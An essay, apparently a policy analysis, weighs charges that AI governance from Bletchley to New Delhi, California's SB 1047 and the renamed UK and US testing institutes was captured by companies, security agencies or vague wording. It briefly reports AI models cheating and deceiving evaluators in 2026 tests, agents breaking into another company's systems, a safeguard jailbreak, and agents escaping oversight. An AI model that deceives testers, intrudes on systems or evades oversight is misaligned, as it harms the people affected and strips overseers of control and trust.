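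Tran and colleagues also directly tested one route to capture. If companies control officials by flooding them with technical material, business comments on AI policy should be unusually full of evidence. But in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, business commenters supplied less evidence relative to the length of their comments, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against capture through public comments, but has no bearing on private meetings, which leave no such record.

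A business-friendly text can also reflect a government's own ambitions rather than industry influence. A ministry responsible for growth wants investment in data centres whether or not anyone lobbies for it.

### Two versions of the charge

In the ethics camp's version of the charge, companies promote concern about distant catastrophe because it does them little harm. A minister preoccupied with future superintelligence is not asking about biased hiring tools or copyright, and any eventual rules, such as licences and expensive tests, burden smaller rivals most. Safety advocates suspect instead that companies and ministries focused on growth want catastrophe off the agenda, because governments that took it seriously might limit the models themselves.

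The two versions lead to different predictions about the summits:

| Summit | If companies promote catastrophe | If companies want it removed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | It leads the agenda, and burdensome rules follow | It stays off the agenda | It led the agenda; the UK passed no AI law |
| Paris, 2025 | Companies protest when it disappears | Companies welcome its disappearance | It disappeared; Anthropic protested, while others showed products |
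| New Delhi, 2026 | Companies press for its return | Voluntary measures take the place of limits | It stayed out; the declaration favoured voluntary measures |

Neither camp's version of the charge fits all three summits. The ethics camp's version explains the Bletchley agenda but not the lack of rules afterwards. Paris and New Delhi fit the safety camp's version, which doesn't explain why companies had been so comfortable at Bletchley.

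California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, is a stronger test because it would have been binding. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, it asked the largest companies for baseline documentation and review of a very narrow class of advanced models. If companies wanted regulation to concentrate on catastrophe, this bill should have pleased them, but large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". A defender of the ethics version can answer that the bill would have burdened the largest companies and not their smaller rivals, so it offered the largest companies no protection from competition. That reply is fair, but it addresses only the part of the theory about competition and doesn't explain why companies fought a bill that would still have directed attention to catastrophe.

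In August 2024, the same month as OpenAI's letter against the bill, the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary research agreements with developers. AI Now's researchers treat the agreements as a sign that government had accepted regulation led by industry expertise. The contrast between the letter and the agreements suggests a simpler explanation, that companies care less about which danger a government names than about whether it makes anything compulsory. This would explain why they were comfortable at all three summits, none of which created a legal duty.

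### Who was in the room at Bletchley

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at the Bletchley summit at only about 100. The guests included the dozen signatories of the civil society communique. Their presence weakens the claim that the UK shut out its critics, although people from research and advocacy groups are no substitute for the workers and communities most affected by AI.

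Access to the smaller meetings mattered more than the overall guest list. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second day of each summit has been for closed conversations between governments and industry, with a "vanishingly small minority" of participants from civil society.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, attended both days at Bletchley. On the second day, she told government leaders and company executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room", according to the institute's published text, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

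Kak's main subject was concentrated power. She objected that people at the summit talked as if ever larger models were inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, which a few companies control, so a government that takes this path for granted strengthens those companies even if it sincerely wants safety. She blamed the existing concentration partly on regulators who had acted too late against business models built on surveillance. She warned the leaders against declaring that systems already on sale were safe, though she did not ask them to stop discussing future risks.

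That day Rishi Sunak announced that companies had committed to testing before release. Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent tests but called the agreement "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national rules. She asked why a developer would change a product if doing so hurt its profits, and whether outside evaluators would have the access, money and legal protection to do their work.

Her account is first-hand evidence of unequal access, but it does not show who proposed limiting the agenda to misuse and loss of control, or whether officials had planned something broader before companies intervened. Early drafts of the agenda and the government's correspondence with developers would help settle this. Ministers also wanted Britain to lead, which gave the UK its own reason to choose a subject that no existing forum dominated.

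### Evidence on how companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, soon after the Bletchley summit. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, funders and people at think tanks, most of them American, and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and selective release of information in 9.

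Some of the examples support the ethics camp's version of the charge. One AI ethics researcher said that people paid so much attention to generated text and images that they ignored uses of AI in policing, surveillance and the military. When critics raised those uses, companies replied that whoever deployed the model was responsible. Other interviewees thought the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation.

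The outcomes the interviewees feared fit the safety camp's version of the charge better. Most worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time. That judgement is nearly three years old and predates the Paris summit, so it is better evidence about the Bletchley summit than about later events.

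*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also covers the later period. The researchers identified 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down harms, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The stories from around Bletchley and Seoul contained about two mechanisms each, and those from around Paris about three.

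The most common argument used to justify the conduct was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, closely followed by complaints about red tape. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness came next. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that governments should concentrate on catastrophe. If fear of extinction were one of the companies' main tools against regulation, it should have appeared among these arguments, particularly in articles from around the time of the Bletchley summit.

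Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people coded each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 their initial labels had no mechanism in common, so the final labels came from discussion. The mechanism "Government adopting industry framing" also comes close to counting agreement with industry as capture, which is the inference that Carpenter warned against.

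Another way to look for industry influence is to examine which risks companies work on. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven model families from 2022 to 2025. Developers regularly addressed discrimination, harmful content and malicious use, but gave far less attention to addiction and to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Research followed a similar pattern. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences dealt with these cognitive and mental health threats.

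Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies neglect harms from heavy use partly because they have no obvious economic reason to encourage people to use their products less. They also name legal compliance, the difficulty of measuring such harms, and industry's hold over academic research, but acknowledge that the list rests largely on their own perception. Their finding is awkward for the ethics camp's version of the capture charge, because discrimination, one of that camp's main concerns, is among the risks companies cover most. The neglected harms come from heavy use, which is also how companies make money.

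### Safety work as an argument against law

Companies can also use real safety work to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law by designing technology that falls outside it, for example by encrypting data so that privacy rules may no longer apply. It changes the law by steering lawmakers towards arrangements it prefers, usually through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI safety techniques can serve the same purpose as lobbying.

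Their clearest example is model evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities. A company first presents evaluation as a young science, then argues that lawmakers should wait for it to mature. Meanwhile, the company offers voluntary promises of the form "if a model shows this ability, we will take that precaution". Since the company knows most about the tests, officials come to rely on it to decide what counts as safe. Dario Amodei took this first step in 2024, when he wrote about SB 1047 that the "nascency" of evaluation was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

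Amodei may have been right about the science, and Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail to make models safer. Yew and Judge show what purpose the techniques can serve, but not that the techniques persuaded any particular legislator. Companies can also use the language of AI ethics this way, without any appeal to catastrophe. Yew and Judge cite earlier research on how companies facing scandals in 2018 promoted "unbiased" facial recognition for police, which moved the discussion from whether police should use it to how to make it fair.

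Metcalf raises a similar worry in a philosophical paper, *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Metcalf argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. The argument gives a reason to inspect safety rules closely, but it does not show that companies wrote the existing rules.

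An episode in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate safety from self-interest. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, questions on risky topics went to an older, weaker model. Users were told about the switch unless the trigger was suspected distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers called this an effort to hamstring open-source research and centralise power in the private sector. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards, but it can also help competitors catch up, so Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the measure.

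### Paris and New Delhi

Cédric O, once the minister responsible for digital affairs, is the best-known French example of a former official working for an AI company. He became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, the leading French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently raised his case.

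This makes industry influence on French AI policy quite plausible, but the lobbying concerned the AI Act, and nothing in the published record connects it to the summit statement. The statement's content is mixed evidence. Its signatories left out the dangers that might lead to limits on models, as the safety camp's version of the charge predicts, but they also wanted to avoid market concentration, a goal the largest companies are unlikely to have requested. President Macron had a political motive for both choices, because promoting French AI meant welcoming investment while resisting American dominance.

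Companies were much more visible in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo cite 600,000 recorded participants, about twice the figure in some other accounts, and note that for the first time people could attend without an invitation. Yet civil society organisations were excluded from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of major technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science policy official, complained about this exclusion on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

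The journalist Karen Hao, who spoke on the same panel, thought corporate control over the meaning of words was among the summit's greatest risks. She said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might support "regulation" in name while preferring voluntary standards. If officials adopt that usage, a government can say it is regulating AI without imposing any requirements. Her worry is about cultural capture, and it is consistent with the New Delhi declaration's preference for voluntary measures.

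Deshmukh and colleagues had found signs of the same approach a month before the summit. India's AI governance guidelines advised regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others had announced Indian programmes in education, health or farming, and Microsoft and Amazon had announced plans for cloud infrastructure and training. The researchers compare this with India's public payments system, which the state built on open standards as an alternative to Big Tech but which Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate.

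There is therefore good evidence from New Delhi that companies had access and liked the result, but again none that the access led to the result. India wanted foreign investment and a reputation as a leader of the Global South, and it might have chosen light rules without any encouragement from companies. The charge would be much stronger with evidence that companies commented on drafts of the declaration and that the word "voluntary" was added afterwards.

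### Testing by permission

The UK has left its testing body, AISI, dependent on the companies it tests, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In July 2025, an MP asked about giving it statutory powers. Feryal Clark began her answer by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and then pointed to existing regulators, as Baroness Lloyd did, according to Parallel Parliament.

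Such dependence gives testers a reason to be gentle, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September 2026, which suggests the risk is real. AISI has not been gentle in public, judging by its reports on cheating models and on Mythos 5's deception. But outsiders cannot know what it chose not to publish or request, so this record is reassuring but not conclusive. Statutory access would remove that doubt and protect companies from the suspicion that they choose their own examiners.

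The closest thing to direct evidence of capture comes from the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying by companies shortened it. To establish capture, a critic would need to confirm that account, rule out other pressures such as officials' fear of falling behind China, and show that 30 days is too short to find serious problems.

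Events later that month do not fit the claim that industry controls the government. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and that Mythos returned only in a limited form with more safeguards. But a different technology company had prompted the action. The Stimson Center says Amazon had alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The government could evidently be harsh with one leading developer, but it was acting case by case, and in September the United States still had no mandatory national framework.

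### The charge against safety philanthropy

Critics also accuse wealthy donors who worry about catastrophe of shaping policy in Washington and London. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. A month earlier, it had reported that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good per pound spent, had influence over Sunak's AI plans.

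The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, explains the danger with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists campaigned for bans on alcohol sales out of conviction, but the bans also enriched bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Incumbent companies would then be the bootleggers, profiting from rules that sincere campaigners had made respectable. Showing that the campaigners are honest therefore does not answer this version of the charge.

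The first difficulty with the charge is that philanthropy may not count as industry. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, it counts only if the donors act as a channel for companies. Open Philanthropy did have a connection to industry, having given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but a foundation that funds research into a danger does not earn money when a regulator takes that danger seriously. Chalkidis and Søgaard define capture more broadly, to include regulation that serves other special interest groups. The charge makes sense under their definition, but it then applies to every organised cause with money.

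The ethics camp has donors too. The laboratory behind the study by Birhane and colleagues acknowledges support from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, among others. This does not show that the study's findings are false. The better objection to the fellowships is that when a government office depends on outsiders to pay for its only AI specialist, it gets advice from someone it did not select. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that some government roles have no public funding or need an outside funder. Public money for these posts would solve the problem, whichever cause the donor favours.

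Policy outcomes also offer some evidence about the charge. In 2023, Biden's executive order, with its special concern for biological models, and the UK's new testing institute both matched what safety-minded donors wanted, though biosecurity officials wanted similar things. If the donors had captured policy that year, they did not hold it for long. Over the next three years, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the summit declarations stopped mentioning loss of control, and Britain passed no AI law.

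### Company warnings and Anthropic's bill

By 2026 the companies were among those warning most loudly about loss of control, which revived the ethics camp's suspicion. In September, Chatham House advised heeding Anthropic's warning without letting it entrench American developers, a position that separates whether a warning is true from how a company uses it. Governments can partly check whether a warning is true. AISI, which had its own tests to draw on, expressed a similar fear about oversight in its November letter to Andy Burnham. How a company uses a warning has to be judged by the laws the company asks for.

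In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

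Stigler's model predicts that a company using fear of catastrophe against smaller competitors would ask for licences and heavy testing duties. Anthropic instead put catastrophe in the bill but set a high bar for acting on it, by including a requirement to go to court. A court might need evidence of imminent danger that only the developer has, and a slowly growing risk, such as the erosion of oversight that AISI describes, might never look imminent. The override matters more to the ethics camp, because states have passed many of the American rules on present harms. How many of those rules it would affect depends on the promised redraft.

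There are innocent explanations. Courts protect companies from arbitrary decisions, and the government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline only four months earlier. A single national standard may also be easier to enforce than fifty different ones. So far the bill is only an attempt at influence, but critics can compare this dated company text with whatever Congress eventually passes. They had no such text for the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi summits.

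## The charge of capture by security agencies

In 2025 the UK and the United States each removed "safety" from the name of the body that tests advanced AI models. Some critics saw this as security capture, in which policy on AI risk follows the priorities of defence, intelligence and policing bodies, and policymakers overlook other harms. This form of capture can happen without help from companies.

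### Security work and securitisation

International relations scholars have a theory of how this can happen. In 1993 Ole Wæver coined the term "securitisation" for the process of turning an ordinary political issue into a security issue. Someone in authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can treat the issue as too urgent for normal debate and justify secrecy or emergency powers. The danger may be real or imaginary, since success depends on persuading the audience.

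These scholars often compare terrorism with road accidents. By one estimate, road accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorism killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments put terrorism near the top of their security agendas and left road deaths to ordinary transport policy.

Later scholars argued that securitisation can also happen through officials' routine decisions about which office handles a subject and with what tools. This account fits the AI institutes better, because ministers renamed them without declaring an emergency.

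To prove securitisation, a critic has to show that the security label reduced debate or disclosure, or gave officials powers they could not otherwise have obtained. Security work can be done without any of these effects. For example, when an official tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, MPs can still question her budget and read her findings. Security capture requires different evidence that other harms received less attention because of the priorities of security bodies. This could happen even if all the security work were open to scrutiny.

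### How Britain renamed its institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

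Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but also that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. The mention of freedom of speech may have been aimed partly at an American audience. At the same conference that day, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He repeated that the institute would not focus on bias, and said his department was addressing it through work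 on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination. Citing Yoshua Bengio's 2025 report, he added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle used milder words in a written statement to Parliament that day, telling MPs that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". Under that description, the institute could still measure any bias it came across. None of the three texts forbids such work, but a team choosing its next project would have little reason to study bias.

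### The American centre and the international network

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). His complaint was nearly the reverse of the critics' charge, since he thought talk of security had produced too many rules. Yet he also promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

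Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It was also to investigate "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick may have left out loss of control because the evidence for it was still too thin to count as "demonstrable", but that can't explain why he left out discrimination, which is one of the best-documented harms from AI.

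Other parts of the centre's new role concerned business more than security. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. The centre was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. In March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had instead described its focus as reducing the risks of models and watermarking AI-generated content so that people could recognise it. But some observers outside government saw continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name.

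Security became more prominent in 2026. In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for "national security testing", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and officials had renegotiated earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took a key role in the government's voluntary testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

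The NSA's role is the best evidence for security capture in either country. An intelligence agency now helps to examine AI models, and the public does not know whose models they are. The old American institute published its assessment of o1 jointly with its British counterpart, so a move towards secret testing would be a loss. But the programme is voluntary, which does not fit well with the emergency powers that securitisation theory predicts, and there is no evidence that the NSA decided which harms the centre would study.

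In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells CAISI, the centre's abbreviation, with an extra S, which may mean its name has changed again.

The international network of these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name, but did not replace it with "security". Ten members, including the UK, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The trade publication MLex noted the omission in its headline, *International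 Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the network's new name reflects its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stresses that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Members have since met in Seoul to continue work on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Security capture is a poor explanation for the change of name, because governments with different priorities can all accept the word "measurement", and the same methods can test for bias or hacking skill.

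### The ethics camp's objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the British government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He doubted that the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle through the agency. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Ministers who wanted faster adoption had reason to take that warning seriously even if they disagreed with the ethics camp.

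Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies used for training, the largest internet platforms would make those choices without democratic scrutiny.

The AI Now Institute was less hostile. In its statement, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), partly welcomed the partnership with Dstl. She noted that AI companies were already offering frontier models for military and intelligence work, where attackers might exploit the models' weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. The British institute could investigate those dangers. But she warned against superficial checks that would give such systems "a clean chit" before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. She may have read too much into the partnership.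 According to Kyle's letter, Dstl helps to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Such an assessment can show whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but not whether the army could safely rely on it.

Khlaaf and West (2025) developed the fullest version of the ethics camp's argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought a society must first decide how much risk it will tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He held that in a democracy, engineers measure the risks and the public's representatives decide which are acceptable. He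 observed that autocracies and military organisations tend to judge risk by the welfare of the regime, while democracies weigh the harm to each individual.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements. At the strictest of four common levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. The developer then writes a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system meets the requirement for a particular use and setting.

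Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of borrowing this vocabulary and discarding what gave it meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". They say, for example, that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set by someone else. Companies also test a model's general capabilities, but these tests cannot establish that it is safe for any particular job. Khlaaf and West say that people excuse these shortcuts by citing an arms race with China, and that national security also suffers because the armed forces then adopt unreliable systems with new weaknesses for enemies to attack.

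Some critics argue that ranking security threats above safety hazards makes safety failures worse, because the threats and hazards interact. For example, an attacker who tampers with a commercial model that the military also uses could cause a targeting error that kills civilians.

This is a powerful criticism of how armed forces adopt AI, but it only partly supports the charge of security capture. In Khlaaf and West's account, AI companies and safety organisations do the reframing, and the security agencies are among its victims. Most of their institutional evidence is American, such as Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that tested models for capabilities and led to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They mention the British institute only briefly, as a body with a similar approach. They also dismissed fears about the "intent" of AI systems as speculative, a judgement that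 looks much weaker now that AI agents have deceived people during tests in 2026.

### The safety camp's objections

Safety advocates also have reason to distrust a security framing. Security officials usually start by asking who wants to cause harm, what means they have and what could stop them. But no hostile state or criminal gang is behind a malfunction, such as a model developing a goal that its developers never intended, and the developer may be a trusted domestic company. Officials who look mainly for enemies may therefore examine that company's models last. Lutnick's instruction to investigate adversaries' AI systems has this weakness. Kyle's letter largely avoids it, since he warned about risks from the models themselves and the British institute continued its research on control.

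A security framing can also feed an arms race. Once leaders regard AI as a source of national power, they may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear an accident, and begin to see delays for testing as dangerous. Kyle told Parliament that the democratic world had to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary that gives his own view, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that a race to the bottom between the leading nations is the most direct path to losing control of artificial general intelligence.

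Khlaaf and West worry about the same arms race, but they think comparing AI to nuclear weapons overstates what AI can do. In their view, AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon. An arms race can therefore be dangerous whether the technology is unreliable or too powerful to control.

### The replies

Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, answered the critics in the announcement by saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the record. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also worked on social questions such as AI's potential to manipulate public opinion. Hogarth can fairly say that security was always important to the institute, but if security had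 been its only focus, officials would not have needed to announce that bias was now outside that focus.

The ministers replied that other parts of government deal with bias, which was a reasonable division of labour. But supporting new remedies for discrimination does not replace testing the most advanced models for it, and few other public bodies could match the institute's access to those models.

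The reply became weaker still in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department that Kyle had said was dealing with bias. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, while the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved to the housing and local government ministry. The fact sheet does not list a department for work on biased AI. That work may have continued, but an applicant wronged by an algorithm would struggle to tell which minister was responsible.

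The move to the Cabinet Office is also evidence against a simple account of capture by security agencies. If defence or policing bodies had taken over the institute, it would more naturally have moved to the Ministry of Defence or the Home Office.

Ministers do act on some present harms. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Neither measure deals with discrimination. He also praised the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Equality law likewise will do little about biased algorithms unless some public body has the skill to examine them.

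In reply, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that although he fears a race, he thinks governments are most likely to cooperate if they focus narrowly on security. He expects that a summit covering extreme risks, social harms and faster adoption together would set supporters of each cause against one another and produce diluted texts. Rules for a few advanced models would also require less of Washington than broad regulation would. He also sees a shared interest in keeping powerful models from criminal and terrorist groups, because China, the United States and the UK all have far more computer systems to protect than any such group does.

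This is the strongest reply because it explains what a security focus could achieve that a broader one could not. It would not excuse neglecting bias, which by his own argument needs a separate forum. So far, the cooperation has mostly been between friendly countries. China does not belong to the international network of institutes, although Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that Chinese experts came to Paris and called for joint work on AI risk.

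### Four cases

AI-assisted fraud fits a security remit well, since it is deliberate and Kyle named it in his letter. But the government has not treated it as a security threat. Police and banks deal with fraud by ordinary means, and in July 2026 ministers moved the Public Sector Fraud Authority to the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The ethics camp sees the main danger in the countermeasures. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. An institute that studied only the fraudsters would miss such harm.

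A biased police tool is a harder case. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies Black people more often than White people, and police stop an innocent man because of it. Nobody attacked the system, and the state was its user. Even before 2025, the institute might never have tested such a tool, because it concentrates on advanced general-purpose models. But if the police used a general-purpose model, the old remit would have covered its biases, while the new one gives the institute no reason to look for them. The institute's partner on crime is now the Home Office, which is responsible for policing and so has an interest in the outcome of such an investigation. That makes security capture plausible here, though there is no evidence that the Home Office asked for bias to be removed from the remit.

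If an AI agent escapes its operators' oversight, there is no human enemy to find, but security engineers can still restrict its access, record what it does, and treat it as a possible insider threat. These methods work only if officials accept that the model itself may be the threat. The American framework of August 2026 concentrates on hacking ability, even though it came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Testing a model's ability can show how much damage it could do, but not whether it would go beyond its instructions.

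Burnham has kept AI risk within ordinary politics, although his warnings about control in November 2026 can look like securitisation. He told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". According to The Straits Times, he also said he did not wish to be alarmist, and he had the institute publish the letter behind his warning. For cyberattacks, he relied on a bill that Parliament can debate and amend. The bill would require essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

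Military AI is the clearest example of what a security framing can leave out. The governments that signed the Paris statement excluded military uses from its scope, so it did not cover a faulty targeting system, even though such a system's errors could kill. They had practical reasons, since few states would negotiate about their weapons at a summit on economic opportunity. The renamed institutes do not fill the gap, because their published remits concentrate on how criminals, terrorists and foreign states might use AI and cover little of how their own countries' armed forces might use it.

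Khlaaf and West would require any military system to stay within a failure limit set for its task and to comply with the laws of war. Some people inside the armed forces share their caution. Khlaaf and West quote Jane Rathbun, then chief information officer of the US Navy, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". Security officials differ on what they want from AI, and some would support stricter testing than developers currently offer.

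## The charge of strategic vagueness

Strategic vagueness is wording that officials deliberately leave unclear because clear wording would lose signatures or create obligations. The Future of Life Institute called the Paris statement extremely vague, and the UK government, which declined to sign it, said it lacked practical clarity, but neither said the drafters had done this on purpose. Both the ethics and safety camps have reason to suspect strategic vagueness, since wording that commits nobody to anything does not help against biased hiring software or an AI system that evades its operators.

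Wording can also cause trouble for reasons other than strategic vagueness. A sentence may be general but still clear, such as "nobody may sell an untested model". Its writers may be uncertain about the science and say so, as ministers did at the AI Seoul Summit when they acknowledged that they needed more data on AI agents. The drafting may also be poor. At Bletchley, frontier AI had included the most advanced models of the day, but ministers in Seoul referred to "current and frontier AI models or systems", as though a frontier model could not be a current one. Nobody seems to gain from that inconsistency, so haste is the most likely explanation.

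### Deliberate ambiguity in diplomacy and organisations

Diplomats call deliberate vagueness "constructive ambiguity", a term generally credited to Henry Kissinger. The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) gives an example. In 1979 the United States said it "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Without the weaker verb, the two countries might not have been able to establish diplomatic relations.

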